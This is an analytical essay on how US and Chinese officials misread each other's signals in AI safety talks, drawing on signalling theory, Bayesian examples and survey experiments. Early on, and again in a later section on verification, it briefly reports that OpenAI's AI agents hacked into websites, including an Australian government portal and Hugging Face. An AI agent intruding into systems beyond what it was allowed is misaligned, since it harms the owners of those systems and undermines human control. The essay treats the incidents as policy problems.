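# How the United States and China Misread Each Other's Signals in AI Negotiations

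## What is being negotiated, and what counts as a misreading

American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2023 the two governments have talked, with long gaps, about the dangers of the technology. The talks have produced a pledge about nuclear weapons, a standing dialogue, a plan for a line on which each government can warn the other of AI incidents, and a spoken understanding about military use. There is no treaty, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, thinks one is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Officials therefore have to judge each other's intentions from a few statements and actions. If they misjudge, they may reject an offer that would have suited them or rely on a promise that the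 other side did not mean to keep.

### The agenda and who speaks for it

The talks keep returning to several subjects. One is how far armed forces may leave decisions to machines. Another is misuse by third parties such as terrorists and criminal gangs, which worries both governments, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). A third is loss of human control, which became a practical matter once the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The governments also discuss how to test frontier AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating models before release, according to The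 Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The remaining subject is incident notification. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel for telling each other about serious AI-related events. The list of results that China's foreign ministry published contains no definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count.

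American export controls on advanced chips affect all of these negotiations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, describes Chinese delegates in 2024 as eager to get the controls lifted, and argues that the United States should keep refusing to trade chips for safety commitments. Such a trade would be linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another.

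Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue. They are also their governments' chief trade negotiators, and the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry said in a statement carried in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping settle the main points when they meet. Trump prefers the name "super intelligence", or SI, so American officials now often use it where Chinese officials say "AI".

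American officials do not always send the same signal, so a Chinese analyst trying to judge US intentions must first decide whom to believe. After the Washington summit in September, Trump told reporters that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Some weeks later, Bessent announced the exchange of testing practices.

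Six meetings mark the course of the official talks:

- Woodside, California, November 2023: Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that their governments would talk about AI, one of the results that analysts singled out in the South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden summit hit pause on troubled US-China relations, delivering some modest deals*.
- Geneva, May 2024: officials held the first government dialogue on AI, which in Singer's judgement brought no meaningful progress.
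- Lima, November 2024: Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Beijing, May 2026: Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- Washington, September 2026: Trump and Xi agreed to establish the dialogue and the incident channel, both of which appear in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).
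- Shenzhen, November 2026: Trump and Xi met again, and Bessent afterwards described an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Signals, framing and readouts

A signal is a statement or act from which another party infers intentions, whether or not the sender meant to communicate anything. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Chinese ministries opposed the move, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Officials in Beijing could take the timing as a message even if nobody in Washington meant it as one.

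A side's framing is its definition of the problem, which determines which proposals it considers relevant. According to Singer, the Americans went to Geneva to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, and the Chinese went to discuss export controls. A delegate who held either view would see the other delegation's main point as a digression.

Most of what outsiders know about a summit comes from readouts, the separate summaries that each government publishes. The consultant Dominic Chiu told the South China Morning Post that after the Woodside summit, the two sides issued parallel statements that framed the relationship differently.

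Official talks, or Track 1, are meetings between governments. Unofficial dialogues, or Track 2, bring together experts and former officials who cannot commit a government. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, an American participant, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" over what comes out of such meetings. This makes it easier to try out ideas, but it also means that a remark from a Track 2 meeting is weak evidence of what either government intends.

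### The test

A misreading is an inference about the other side's intention or meaning that differs from what that side intended or meant. Establishing a misreading requires evidence of both what the sender meant and what the receiver inferred.

A hostile belief is a misreading only if it is false, but much commentary on the two countries describes what each side believes without establishing whether the belief is true. After Woodside, Stephen Olson of the Hinrich Foundation told the South China Morning Post that China, "correctly or incorrectly", believes the United States is determined to block its rise. He said, with the same qualifier, that the United States believes China wants to usurp the American-led order.

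The same caution applies to Trump's remark in September 2026 that the Chinese "want to stop our progress". The remark is decent evidence of what he inferred, or at least of what he wanted the public to think he inferred, but it is not evidence of Chinese intentions. Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as ‘very productive’* reports that, by the Chinese account, Xi had called for cooperation on AI and joint efforts against misuse. That does not settle the matter either, because a government that did hope to slow American companies down could just as easily publish the same words.

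Three other situations can look like a misreading from outside. In a real disagreement, each side understands the other well enough but wants something different. In deliberate ambiguity, both sides know that they interpret a wording differently, and they leave it vague so that they can agree. In the third situation, the sender makes a promise without intending to keep it. A receiver who believes the promise misjudges the sender's intentions, but this is deception because the sender caused the error on purpose. A better explanation can clear up a misreading, but it will not resolve a real disagreement, and it may wreck an agreement that depends on vague wording.

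In a hypothetical case, the American delegation uses a session of the dialogue to offer an exchange of methods for testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Each side would describe how it organises its red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave to find its weak points. Officials in Beijing conclude that the offer is intelligence gathering, because anyone who learns how Chinese laboratories test their models also learns what the tests miss. The suspicion has some basis. Singer, who favours such exchanges, warns that they could accidentally reveal intellectual property or national security information. He would have neither side explain how its testers coax models into disclosing sensitive data.

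The case is a misreading if the American negotiating instructions listed preventing accidents as the aim and barred questions about particular Chinese models, while a Chinese internal assessment from the same weeks described the offer as spying. It would also be evidence of a misreading if the American team shared its own methods first and asked for little in return, since a team sent to spy would be unlikely to do that.

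The Chinese assessment might instead accept that the Americans want safer models but still advise refusal. Its drafters may fear that an exchange would show how far behind Chinese testing is, or they may want chip controls eased first. They may also think such work belongs under the United Nations. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance. Any of these reasons would make the case a real disagreement rather than a misreading, even if a Chinese spokesman publicly complained of espionage, because officials may make accusations they don't believe as a bargaining move.

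Deliberate ambiguity would leave traces in the drafts. Suppose the delegations agree in writing to exchange "best practices in testing", by which the Americans mean test results on dangerous capabilities and the Chinese mean general procedures. If earlier drafts specified one meaning or the other, and both teams removed the detail because they could not agree on it, neither side misread the other. If each delegation instead went home sure that the other shared its meaning, both sides misread the agreement.

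The decisive evidence that a promise was insincere would be in American files. If the American delegation assured its Chinese hosts that no intelligence agency would see their answers, but the files showed that an intelligence agency had drafted the questions, Beijing's suspicion would be correct.

Real cases will be messier because people within a government can have different aims. The Treasury might intend the offer as a safety measure while an intelligence agency plans to take advantage of it, and Chinese officials would then be right about the agency and wrong about the Treasury. If there is no evidence of what the sender meant, or none of what the receiver inferred, the case has to stay undecided.

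### Why the evidence is thin

The documents that would settle such a case are secret, and for talks this recent they will probably stay secret for years. The governments meet in private and sometimes publish no agreed text. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the public knows of it because Bessent described it on television. China published a readout of that summit, but the White House had not released one when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

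Officials also write readouts with a domestic audience in mind. The White House's fact sheet on the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access for American beef. It contains nothing about AI, although the Chinese foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to government talks on the subject. Readers can infer from the omission what the White House wanted to advertise to farmers and manufacturers, but not what Trump thought he had agreed to.

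Later accounts might fill the gap, but they come mostly from Americans. Both Singer and Ryan Hass, a former US official now at Brookings, attribute the failure of the 2024 talks to mismatched expectations. Hass also criticizes Washington, calling the meeting "shambolic" and faulting the Biden administration's effort for poor diplomatic preparation. Still, when an American analyst writes that the Chinese delegates came to get export controls lifted, that is an American inference about Chinese motives. Chinese scholars write about the talks too. Fudan University (2026), for instance, published an assessment that credits the Beijing summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, but this judgment of the summit's value does little to show how Chinese officials interpreted American proposals.

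The imbalance damages the test. American recollections are evidence of what Americans meant by their own signals and what they inferred from Chinese ones, but evidence of what the Chinese meant or inferred is lacking. The Chinese half of the comparison is therefore missing whichever side sends the signal, which is a reason for caution about any claim that one side reads signals worse than the other.

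### Why AI is harder to read than missiles

American and Soviet arms negotiators also distrusted each other, but they were negotiating over physical objects. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and a treaty can cap the number of launchers and warheads. In 1961, satellite photographs led American analysts to lower their estimates of the Soviet long-range missile force, which they had greatly overstated in the late 1950s.

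Developers find out what an AI model can do by testing it. The model is a computer file, so nobody can judge its abilities by looking at the building that houses it. Singer describes the tests in both countries as nascent, largely nonstandardized and technically complex. The results also go out of date as developers update models after release and users discover previously unnoticed abilities. So when one government vouches for a model's safety, the other has little to check the claim against. But Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's. If laboratories in both countries can independently reach similar results, tests might one day help each government check the other's claims, as satellite photographs did.

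No state has a monopoly on AI, as Edelman points out in the Brookings discussion. Moving a missile was an act of state because governments owned the missiles, but private companies hold the AI models. A company's conduct can therefore look like a signal from its government when the government had no part in it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents like OpenAI's got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for an intrusion of this kind at Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Had the target been a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that explanation, and American officials would face the same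 decision about an agent from a Chinese company.

The two sides also have no agreed unit for measuring the American lead. In September 2026 Trump said it was "at least a year", then perhaps a year and a half, and added that some people said two. Inspectors cannot verify a lead in years, and its size depends on whether one compares chips, released models, or models that companies keep to themselves. Negotiators who cannot measure the gap will struggle to write equal concessions, and each side can suspect that mutual restraint would set it back more than the other. Trump expressed this kind of suspicion when he told CBS News and other reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was leading "by a lot".

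## Theory: when a rival's promise should be believed

An American official who suspects, as Trump does, that the Chinese government wants to slow American companies down cannot find out by asking, because the Chinese government would deny it whether or not it was true. Chinese officials have the same problem when Americans assure them that an exchange of testing methods is not a cover for spying. Scholars of international relations have studied this problem since the Cold War, mostly in relation to threats of war. They usually advise asking what a government would lose by making a promise it did not intend to keep.

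### Cheap talk and costly signals

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished "signals", which are statements of intention that are easy to make, from "indices", which are behaviour that is too difficult to fake or too much a part of the actor's nature. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, equates the pair with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals, so the word "signal" now covers both. A defence ministry engages in cheap talk if it announces that it will never strike without a commander's personal approval. Buying weapons that cannot fire without a commander's key, and letting foreigners inspect them, is closer to an index.

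Rivals can sometimes believe each other's cheap talk, meaning statements that take no sacrifice to make. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that the more closely two sides' interests agree, the more precise their cheap talk can be. Suppose Beijing warns Washington that a criminal gang is using a stolen model against banks in both countries. Beijing would gain little from a false alarm, so American officials have reason to act on the warning. They have much less reason to accept a bare assurance that the Chinese military is not using the same model against American banks. Where interests overlap only in part, a rough statement may be credible when an exact one is not. A government might truthfully admit that its testing is weak but understate how weak, to avoid looking like the junior party.

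When interests diverge further, the sender has to put something at stake. Fearon (1997) described two ways of doing so in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders tie their hands when they make a threat or promise that they would suffer for abandoning, for instance because voters would punish the retreat. They sink costs when they spend something upfront that they cannot recover, typically by mobilising troops. In the equilibrium of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

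In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that tied hands and sunk costs differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on later events. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies all four to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | AI example from CSET |
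|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a sender who breaks the promise pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, a sender who keeps the promise recovers some of the cost | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

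A public commitment to test models ties a government's hands only if somebody would notice a breach and punish the government for it. Money spent on a test facility cannot be recovered whether or not the government acts on the results, so it is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a government indifferent to safety would have spent it on something else. Chip accounting is a yearly expense for its operator, and Quek points out that a sender may stop paying instalments, so a promise of this kind can need a tied-hands pledge to support it. Work on interpretable models is expensive at first, but a developer that uses what it learns may recover part of the expense because its systems fail less often.

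Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's example of the United States building a nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. A national AI testing centre involves both, and a president who announces it on television also ties their own hands to some extent.

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it fails to make good on them. That fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it keeps its promise. The definition also leaves out that an expense is persuasive only when an insincere sender would be less willing to bear it than a sincere one. A test facility may cost a billion dollars and still be poor evidence of good intentions, because a government that wanted more dangerous weapons would also have uses for it.

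### A misreading without irrationality

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, makes the comparison exact. Suppose a government has to judge whether a rival means its pledge not to send AI agents into foreign power grids. Before the pledge, the government sees a 30% chance that the rival is sincere. A sincere rival would make the pledge 95% of the time. How much the government should revise its estimate then depends on how often an insincere rival would make the same pledge.

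If the pledge is only a sentence in a speech, most insincere rivals will make it too, say 80% of them. Out of 1,000 imaginary rivals, 300 are sincere, and 285 of those make the pledge. The other 700 are insincere, and 560 of those make it. So 845 rivals make the pledge, and 285 of them are sincere:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 34%

The pledge has hardly changed the government's belief. Now suppose the rival also gives its agents' activity logs to a third country, which will publish any sign of an intrusion. An insincere rival would have to give up its operations or risk exposure, so perhaps only 20% would agree to this. The number of insincere rivals who make the pledge falls from 560 to 140, and the government's belief that the rival is sincere rises to 285/425, or about 67%.

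But the receiver may not know how much the arrangement costs the sender. It might think that insincere rivals could easily doctor the logs, and that 60% of them would therefore sign. By that estimate, 420 insincere rivals make the pledge, and the receiver's belief that the rival is sincere reaches only 285/705, or about 40%. If the rival is in fact sincere, the receiver has misread it. With a correct estimate of the cost, it would have thought sincerity twice as likely as not, but it now thinks the rival is probably lying. The receiver applied the formula correctly but made an honest mistake about conditions inside another country.

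Washington and Beijing could both make this kind of mistake. Chinese officials may underestimate the trouble Congress could make for a president who broke a public pledge. American officials may underestimate how much a Chinese ministry sacrifices by opening its records to foreigners. In each case, the sender knows what it is risking or giving up and can easily forget that the receiver does not. Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* that leaders generally think their own intentions are clear, especially when they have no wish to expand, and so rarely try to see their actions from an adversary's point of view. In 1907 and 1908, President Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension between the United States and Japan, hoping that Britain would restrain the Japanese. British officials concluded instead that they needed to warn Washington.

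The effect of a pledge also depends on the starting belief. A government that initially saw a 10% chance that its rival was honest, instead of 30%, would raise its estimate only to about 35% after the pledge with the logs, even if it judged the cost correctly. Jervis draws on a finding from cognitive psychology that images of others change slowly, even in the face of much contrary evidence. A government with a bad reputation may therefore have to send several costly signals before a rival thinks it more likely honest than not.

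Officials also make errors that Bayes' rule does not justify. According to Snyder's summary of Jervis's work, they tend to see what they expect to see. They overestimate how far an opponent intends the harm it causes and underestimate how far it is reacting to them. They may also think less of a proposal merely because an adversary made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo adds that a country's leaders focus on vivid personal impressions, while its intelligence analysts focus on the adversary's weapons. On AI, a president might judge his counterpart by their conversation at a summit while the agencies counted the other country's data centres, and they could reach opposite conclusions.

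### Reassurance and coercive bargaining

Much of this theory was developed to explain leaders who want to look ready to fight, but a government that offers a safety pledge usually wants to look harmless. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that looking harmless is harder. In reassurance, a government tries to show that its goals are compatible with the receiver's, so a hostile government has reason to play down its aims. In coercive bargaining, a moderate government has reason to exaggerate how far its goals conflict with the receiver's, or how much it cares, to win larger concessions.

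According to Yoder, reassurance makes sense only under certain conditions. The receiver must be unsure what the sender wants, and the sender must not be so hostile that it would rather pursue its aims immediately than reassure the receiver first. The receiver must also be able to protect itself in a way that hurts the sender, because otherwise the sender gains nothing by reducing the receiver's distrust. As a receiver, the United States meets this last condition because it can withhold advanced chips from China.

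An honest sender can signal resolve with almost no sacrifice. A president who intends to defend an ally loses nothing by promising it in public, because he will never face voters' anger over a retreat. Reassurance usually requires more sacrifice, even from an honest sender. A government that limits its military AI becomes more vulnerable to the rival it is trying to reassure, and to third countries that accept no limits. Tying one's hands with a public promise also works less well for reassurance, because a hawkish public may not mind if its leader breaks a promise to an adversary.

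In the same calculation, suppose the pledge with the logs is so risky that only half of sincere rivals make it, instead of 95%, while 20% of insincere ones still do. The pledge then raises the receiver's belief that the rival is sincere from 30% to about 52%, instead of 67%. The other half of sincere rivals stay silent, and a receiver who notices the silence lowers that belief from 30% to about 21%. A sincere government can therefore lose trust by refusing a risk that its own security advisers would call reckless.

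A state's promises are also harder to judge when its power is growing. A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because early hostility would provoke resistance that might stop its rise. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers could not tell what China wanted in the early 2000s, when even a hostile China would have behaved well. In AI, the same doubt can apply to the United States. If American companies are pulling ahead, Chinese officials have to ask whether American restraint would last once Washington no longer needed it.

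The aim behind an action is also often unclear. Yoder lists several possible motives for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, military power, control of shipping and national identity. Only some of these give Americans much to fear. A hostile state trying to reassure a rival will attribute its conduct to whichever motive worries the rival least. In bargaining, by contrast, a government has an incentive to name its real priority, because doing so makes it more likely to get it. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable. Such an admission requires no action, but the government making it gives up a chance of winning on the lesser issue.

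Suppose Beijing proposes that neither country release a model above a certain level of ability until specialists from both have tested it. If the proposal is meant as reassurance, it is an attempt to show that China fears accidents and is willing to admit foreign testers. American officials should then ask whether China would make the same offer if it only wanted to catch up. It probably would, since a delay hurts the leader more than the follower, so the offer alone is weak evidence. The offer would be stronger evidence if Beijing let Americans test a Chinese model first.

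If the proposal is coercive bargaining, it is an opening bid. The Chinese negotiators may have set the threshold to cover American models but few Chinese ones, and they may be exaggerating how much they care about it in the hope of trading it for something else. American officials would then do well to name their own threshold and wait. But if Beijing meant the offer as reassurance, that response may lead the Chinese to conclude that Washington does not take accidents seriously. American officials who mistake a bargaining bid for reassurance may concede something and get nothing in return.

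Existing proposals present the same problem with the roles reversed. The United States issued a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023. In October, China proposed its Global AI Initiative, which Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes as a response that offered an alternative. The declaration was reassurance if Washington published it to show that it accepted limits on its armed forces. But Chinese officials could have taken it as an attempt to write rules that suited American weapons, and answered with a rival draft. The order of the documents fits either account, so it cannot show that there was a misreading.

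A government can also play both games at once, as the United States and China do when they bargain over Taiwan while unsure of each other's wider aims. Even a threat contains an assurance, since "stop or I'll shoot" won't persuade someone who expects to be shot anyway. If Washington threatened to cut off chips unless Beijing accepted safety tests, Beijing would have to believe that accepting them would keep the chips coming. Outside observers can easily notice one half of such a message and miss the other. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) gives the example of a government that evacuates civilians in a crisis out of prudence but appears to be preparing for war.

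### What could make restraint in AI credible

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argues that it is urgent to find ways for governments to show that their AI development is benign. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply signalling theory to this problem. It concerns a hypothetical future in which the United States acquires AI better than humans at most or all mental work, well before other countries do. Rivals might fear that this would give Washington a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not at all sure that such an advantage is possible, but a rival who believed it was might attack first. They ask how Washington could show restraint, by which they mean a decision not to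 threaten another country's survival even if it could.

In the formal model, an American government cannot prove its restraint by spending money, because an aggressive government would be willing to spend more. Suppose a war would leave each side 10 units worse off, and domination is worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would spend up to 10 on a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive government would spend up to 60, because peace saves it the 10 and gives it the chance to gain 50 later. It can therefore match any sum that a restrained government is willing to spend. Since the rival sees the same signal from both, if it thought there was a 30% chance that the government was restrained, it has no reason to change that estimate. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

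Tied hands can work in the model. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 50, an aggressive government has no reason to break it. Both kinds of government then make the pledge and keep it, so the pledge doesn't reveal which kind is sincere, but the rival no longer needs to know. A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might forgive a broken promise to an adversary, particularly if the country profited, and experiments on this have had mixed results. Other governments could do little to a state that no longer depended on them. Incentives that seem strong today may have almost no effect on a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

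Their near-term proposals are more modest. Washington could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of caution about force, require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and let more legislators see secret programmes for AI-derived weapons. They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. Some could also backfire. A new rule on AI weapons, meant to reassure China, might lead Chinese officials to conclude that such weapons were close and so speed up the competition.

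Stronger measures would change what a government can do or what it stands to lose. In an escrow arrangement, which is a reducible cost, the United States would place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips, which American companies could keep using remotely while the host country had the power to seize or destroy them. The United States might also try to build AI that could not help subjugate another country, but rivals would have to believe both that the known systems lacked this ability and that no secret system existed. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such far-reaching limits on its sovereignty today.

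They give diplomacy a supporting role. Private assurances are cheap talk, and the higher the stakes, the less anyone should rely on them. Still, officials who stress the same aims over several years provide some evidence of what they want, and they can point to uses of AI that would benefit both countries, such as eradicating disease. Countries also need negotiators to work out and monitor the costlier measures. Regular meetings let a government find out whether its assurances are having any effect, which helps when it does not know how its signals look to others.

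None of this guarantees what a government will intend in the future. Standard models of signalling treat a state's character as constant, but elections and appointments change who is in charge, and people change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. If a receiver is 67% sure that a rival is sincere now, and thinks a sincere rival has a 25% chance of turning hostile before the promise matters, it can be only about 50% confident that the promise will hold. A Chinese official can therefore read an American president correctly and still doubt the president's pledge. Repeated meetings help a little, because they provide fresh evidence about whoever currently holds power.

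*Demonstrating Restraint* deals only with American promises and leaves other countries' promises to later research. The type shift problem also applies to Chinese pledges, in a different form. Xi has no term limit, so policy may change less often in Beijing than in Washington, but outsiders see little of the debate that would precede a change. In a more open system, officials find it hard to hide hostile plans, so seeing no sign of them offers some reassurance.

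Patell and Guest reach a more hopeful conclusion when they relax their assumptions. A real rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States was about to gain one, and whether Washington would use it. Such a rival needs only enough confidence in American goodwill, not proof of it, to see an attack as the worse choice. If the rival expects to catch up later, the promise does not have to be permanent.

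### When interests really are opposed

All of this would matter less if rivals usually read each other correctly but wanted incompatible things. It is easy to argue that this is true of AI, because each government wants its own armed forces and companies to lead, and better communication does not allow both to be first. Some realist scholars go further. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) summarises their view that states have to assume the worst about each other's intentions, so even two states that mean no harm will compete.

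Opposed interests can also produce conflict when neither side is mistaken. Suppose a declining power and a rising one could share some disputed benefit today, and each knows exactly what the other wants. The declining power also knows that in ten years its rival will be strong enough to demand all of it, and that nothing binds the rival to today's bargain, so it may prefer to fight now. Patell and Guest cite this argument, by the political scientist Robert Powell, as a case in which bargaining fails despite complete information. A Chinese government that expected a permanent American lead in AI could reason the same way, as could an American government that expected China to overtake it.

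Jervis gives the example of the Vietnam War. In the 1960s American leaders worked hard to make their threat of a long and punishing war credible to North Vietnam. They underestimated how much the North valued reunification, so they did not see that it was willing to fight that war. But Jervis doubts that they could have solved the problem even without this misreading, because the two sides' aims would still have clashed.

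Yoder's account of recent Chinese policy gives the objection some support. He thinks that as China's rise slowed and the two countries came to see their goals as incompatible, Beijing stopped playing down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea and began to stress its willingness to fight for them. Americans who now infer a conflict of interest from Chinese statements may be right. They could still misjudge how large the conflict is, because bargainers gain by overstating their demands. American negotiators have the same incentive, so Chinese officials can make the same error.

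Yoder argues that partly credible signals are often still possible, and that realists go too far when they conclude that reassurance is hopeless. He suggests that a worried state should keep up some limited containment whatever its rival promises, so that a hostile rival gains less by pretending to have good intentions. Jervis finds it hard to name even a mild international conflict in which each side fully understood the other's views. According to Snyder, Jervis also pointed out that real conflicts of interest often exist alongside misperception.

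Showing that two governments misread each other is therefore not enough to explain why their talks failed. The explanation also depends on whether they would have agreed if each had known the other's true minimum terms. If those terms overlapped, the misreading prevented a deal; otherwise, it wasted time and goodwill at most. Theory can identify the quantities that matter, such as how often an insincere government would make a given pledge, but not their values. The percentages in the example above are invented, and nobody has measured their equivalents for Washington and Beijing. If Singer is right that the Chinese delegation came to the 2024 Geneva meeting for relief from chip controls, and the Americans had no intention of granting it, perfect understanding would not have produced a bargain on chips. It might have left the delegates more time for a subject on which they could agree.

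## Experiments on signals, concessions and negotiators from different cultures

In an experiment, a researcher can know both what a sender meant and what a receiver inferred. One way is to have people play a game, randomly assign the sender a motive, and record how the receiver responds. Survey experiments are simpler. Each respondent reads a randomly assigned version of a short scenario, so the researcher can attribute a large difference in average answers to the wording. These surveys can show that people judge a proposal differently depending on who makes it or what the proposer gives up. They seldom show whether people judged correctly, because the countries in the scenarios are usually invented and have no real intentions to check the answers against.

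### What senders pay and what receivers notice

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reported three experiments on sunk costs. Participants played a game for real rewards, some online and some in a laboratory with people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The sender made a threat and could attach a nonrefundable payment of 2, on a scale from 0 to 10. Quek designed the game so that only senders willing to fight would pay if everyone reasoned as signalling theory assumes.

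Senders given high resolve were more likely to pay. But receivers were about as likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid, so they did not use the payment to judge the sender's resolve. Governments could make the same mistake. Suppose Washington lets foreign inspectors into an AI testing centre and Beijing does not respond. American officials may conclude that Beijing understood the gesture and rejected it, when Chinese officials had given it little weight.

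A second set of experiments, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, compared the four kinds of cost that CSET later applied to AI. In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They all read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each respondent then learned about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

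| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost raised the average by 0.85 points over a free threat, and a high reducible cost raised it by 1.84. If cost made no difference, chance would produce gaps this large less than 0.1% of the time. Tied hands added 0.46 points, a gap chance would produce about 3.5% of the time. Instalment costs added 0.35, a gap chance would produce about 15% of the time, which is too often to count as a finding by the usual standard. According to the paper's abstract, however, all four kinds improve credibility when the cost is high.

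Low costs did not help, except when the sender could recover them. For the other three kinds, the average was slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, though these differences could easily be chance. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a small, half-hearted signal may show that the sender lacks the will to send a bigger one. The conjecture may also explain the result of the earlier game, in which the payment was only 2. If it applies to AI negotiations, a government that offers a minor concession to test the other side's interest would gain no trust by it. That is a guess, because Quek's scenario involved a threat of war and not an offer.

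Quek concludes that reducible costs are special because they work even when they are low. The averages give some reason to doubt this. All four ratings in the first column are for threats with a cost of zero, so they should be about equal, but they range from 3.11 to 4.45. Respondents apparently reacted to how the scenario described a cost of zero. This 1.34-point difference is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments. Reducible costs also started from the lowest rating, which makes their rise look steeper. At a cost of 2 or 10, a threat backed by reducible costs was about as believable as one backed by tied hands.

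Free threats were fairly persuasive too. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of respondents who read about a free threat found it credible. In the earlier games, 51% of online receivers and 56% of laboratory receivers backed down when they received one. Many people evidently assume at first that a speaker means what it says, even when it gives up nothing by saying it, at least if they know nothing else about the speaker.

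Receivers can also put too much trust in a signal that took effort to send. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) tested promises that took different amounts of effort to send. Recipients trusted senders more often when the promise had taken more effort, but those senders were not significantly more trustworthy than the others. When asked directly, however, recipients did not say that they considered the higher-effort promises more reliable. An official may likewise call a rival's pledge worthless but act as though it means something, or the reverse, which makes diplomatic evidence hard to interpret.

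Senders may also not have intended any message. Altman and Quek (2024) argue that much of what scholars interpret as sinking costs to show resolve has other plausible explanations. A state may instead be trying to shift the military balance in its favour, or paying in advance for part of a conflict it expects.

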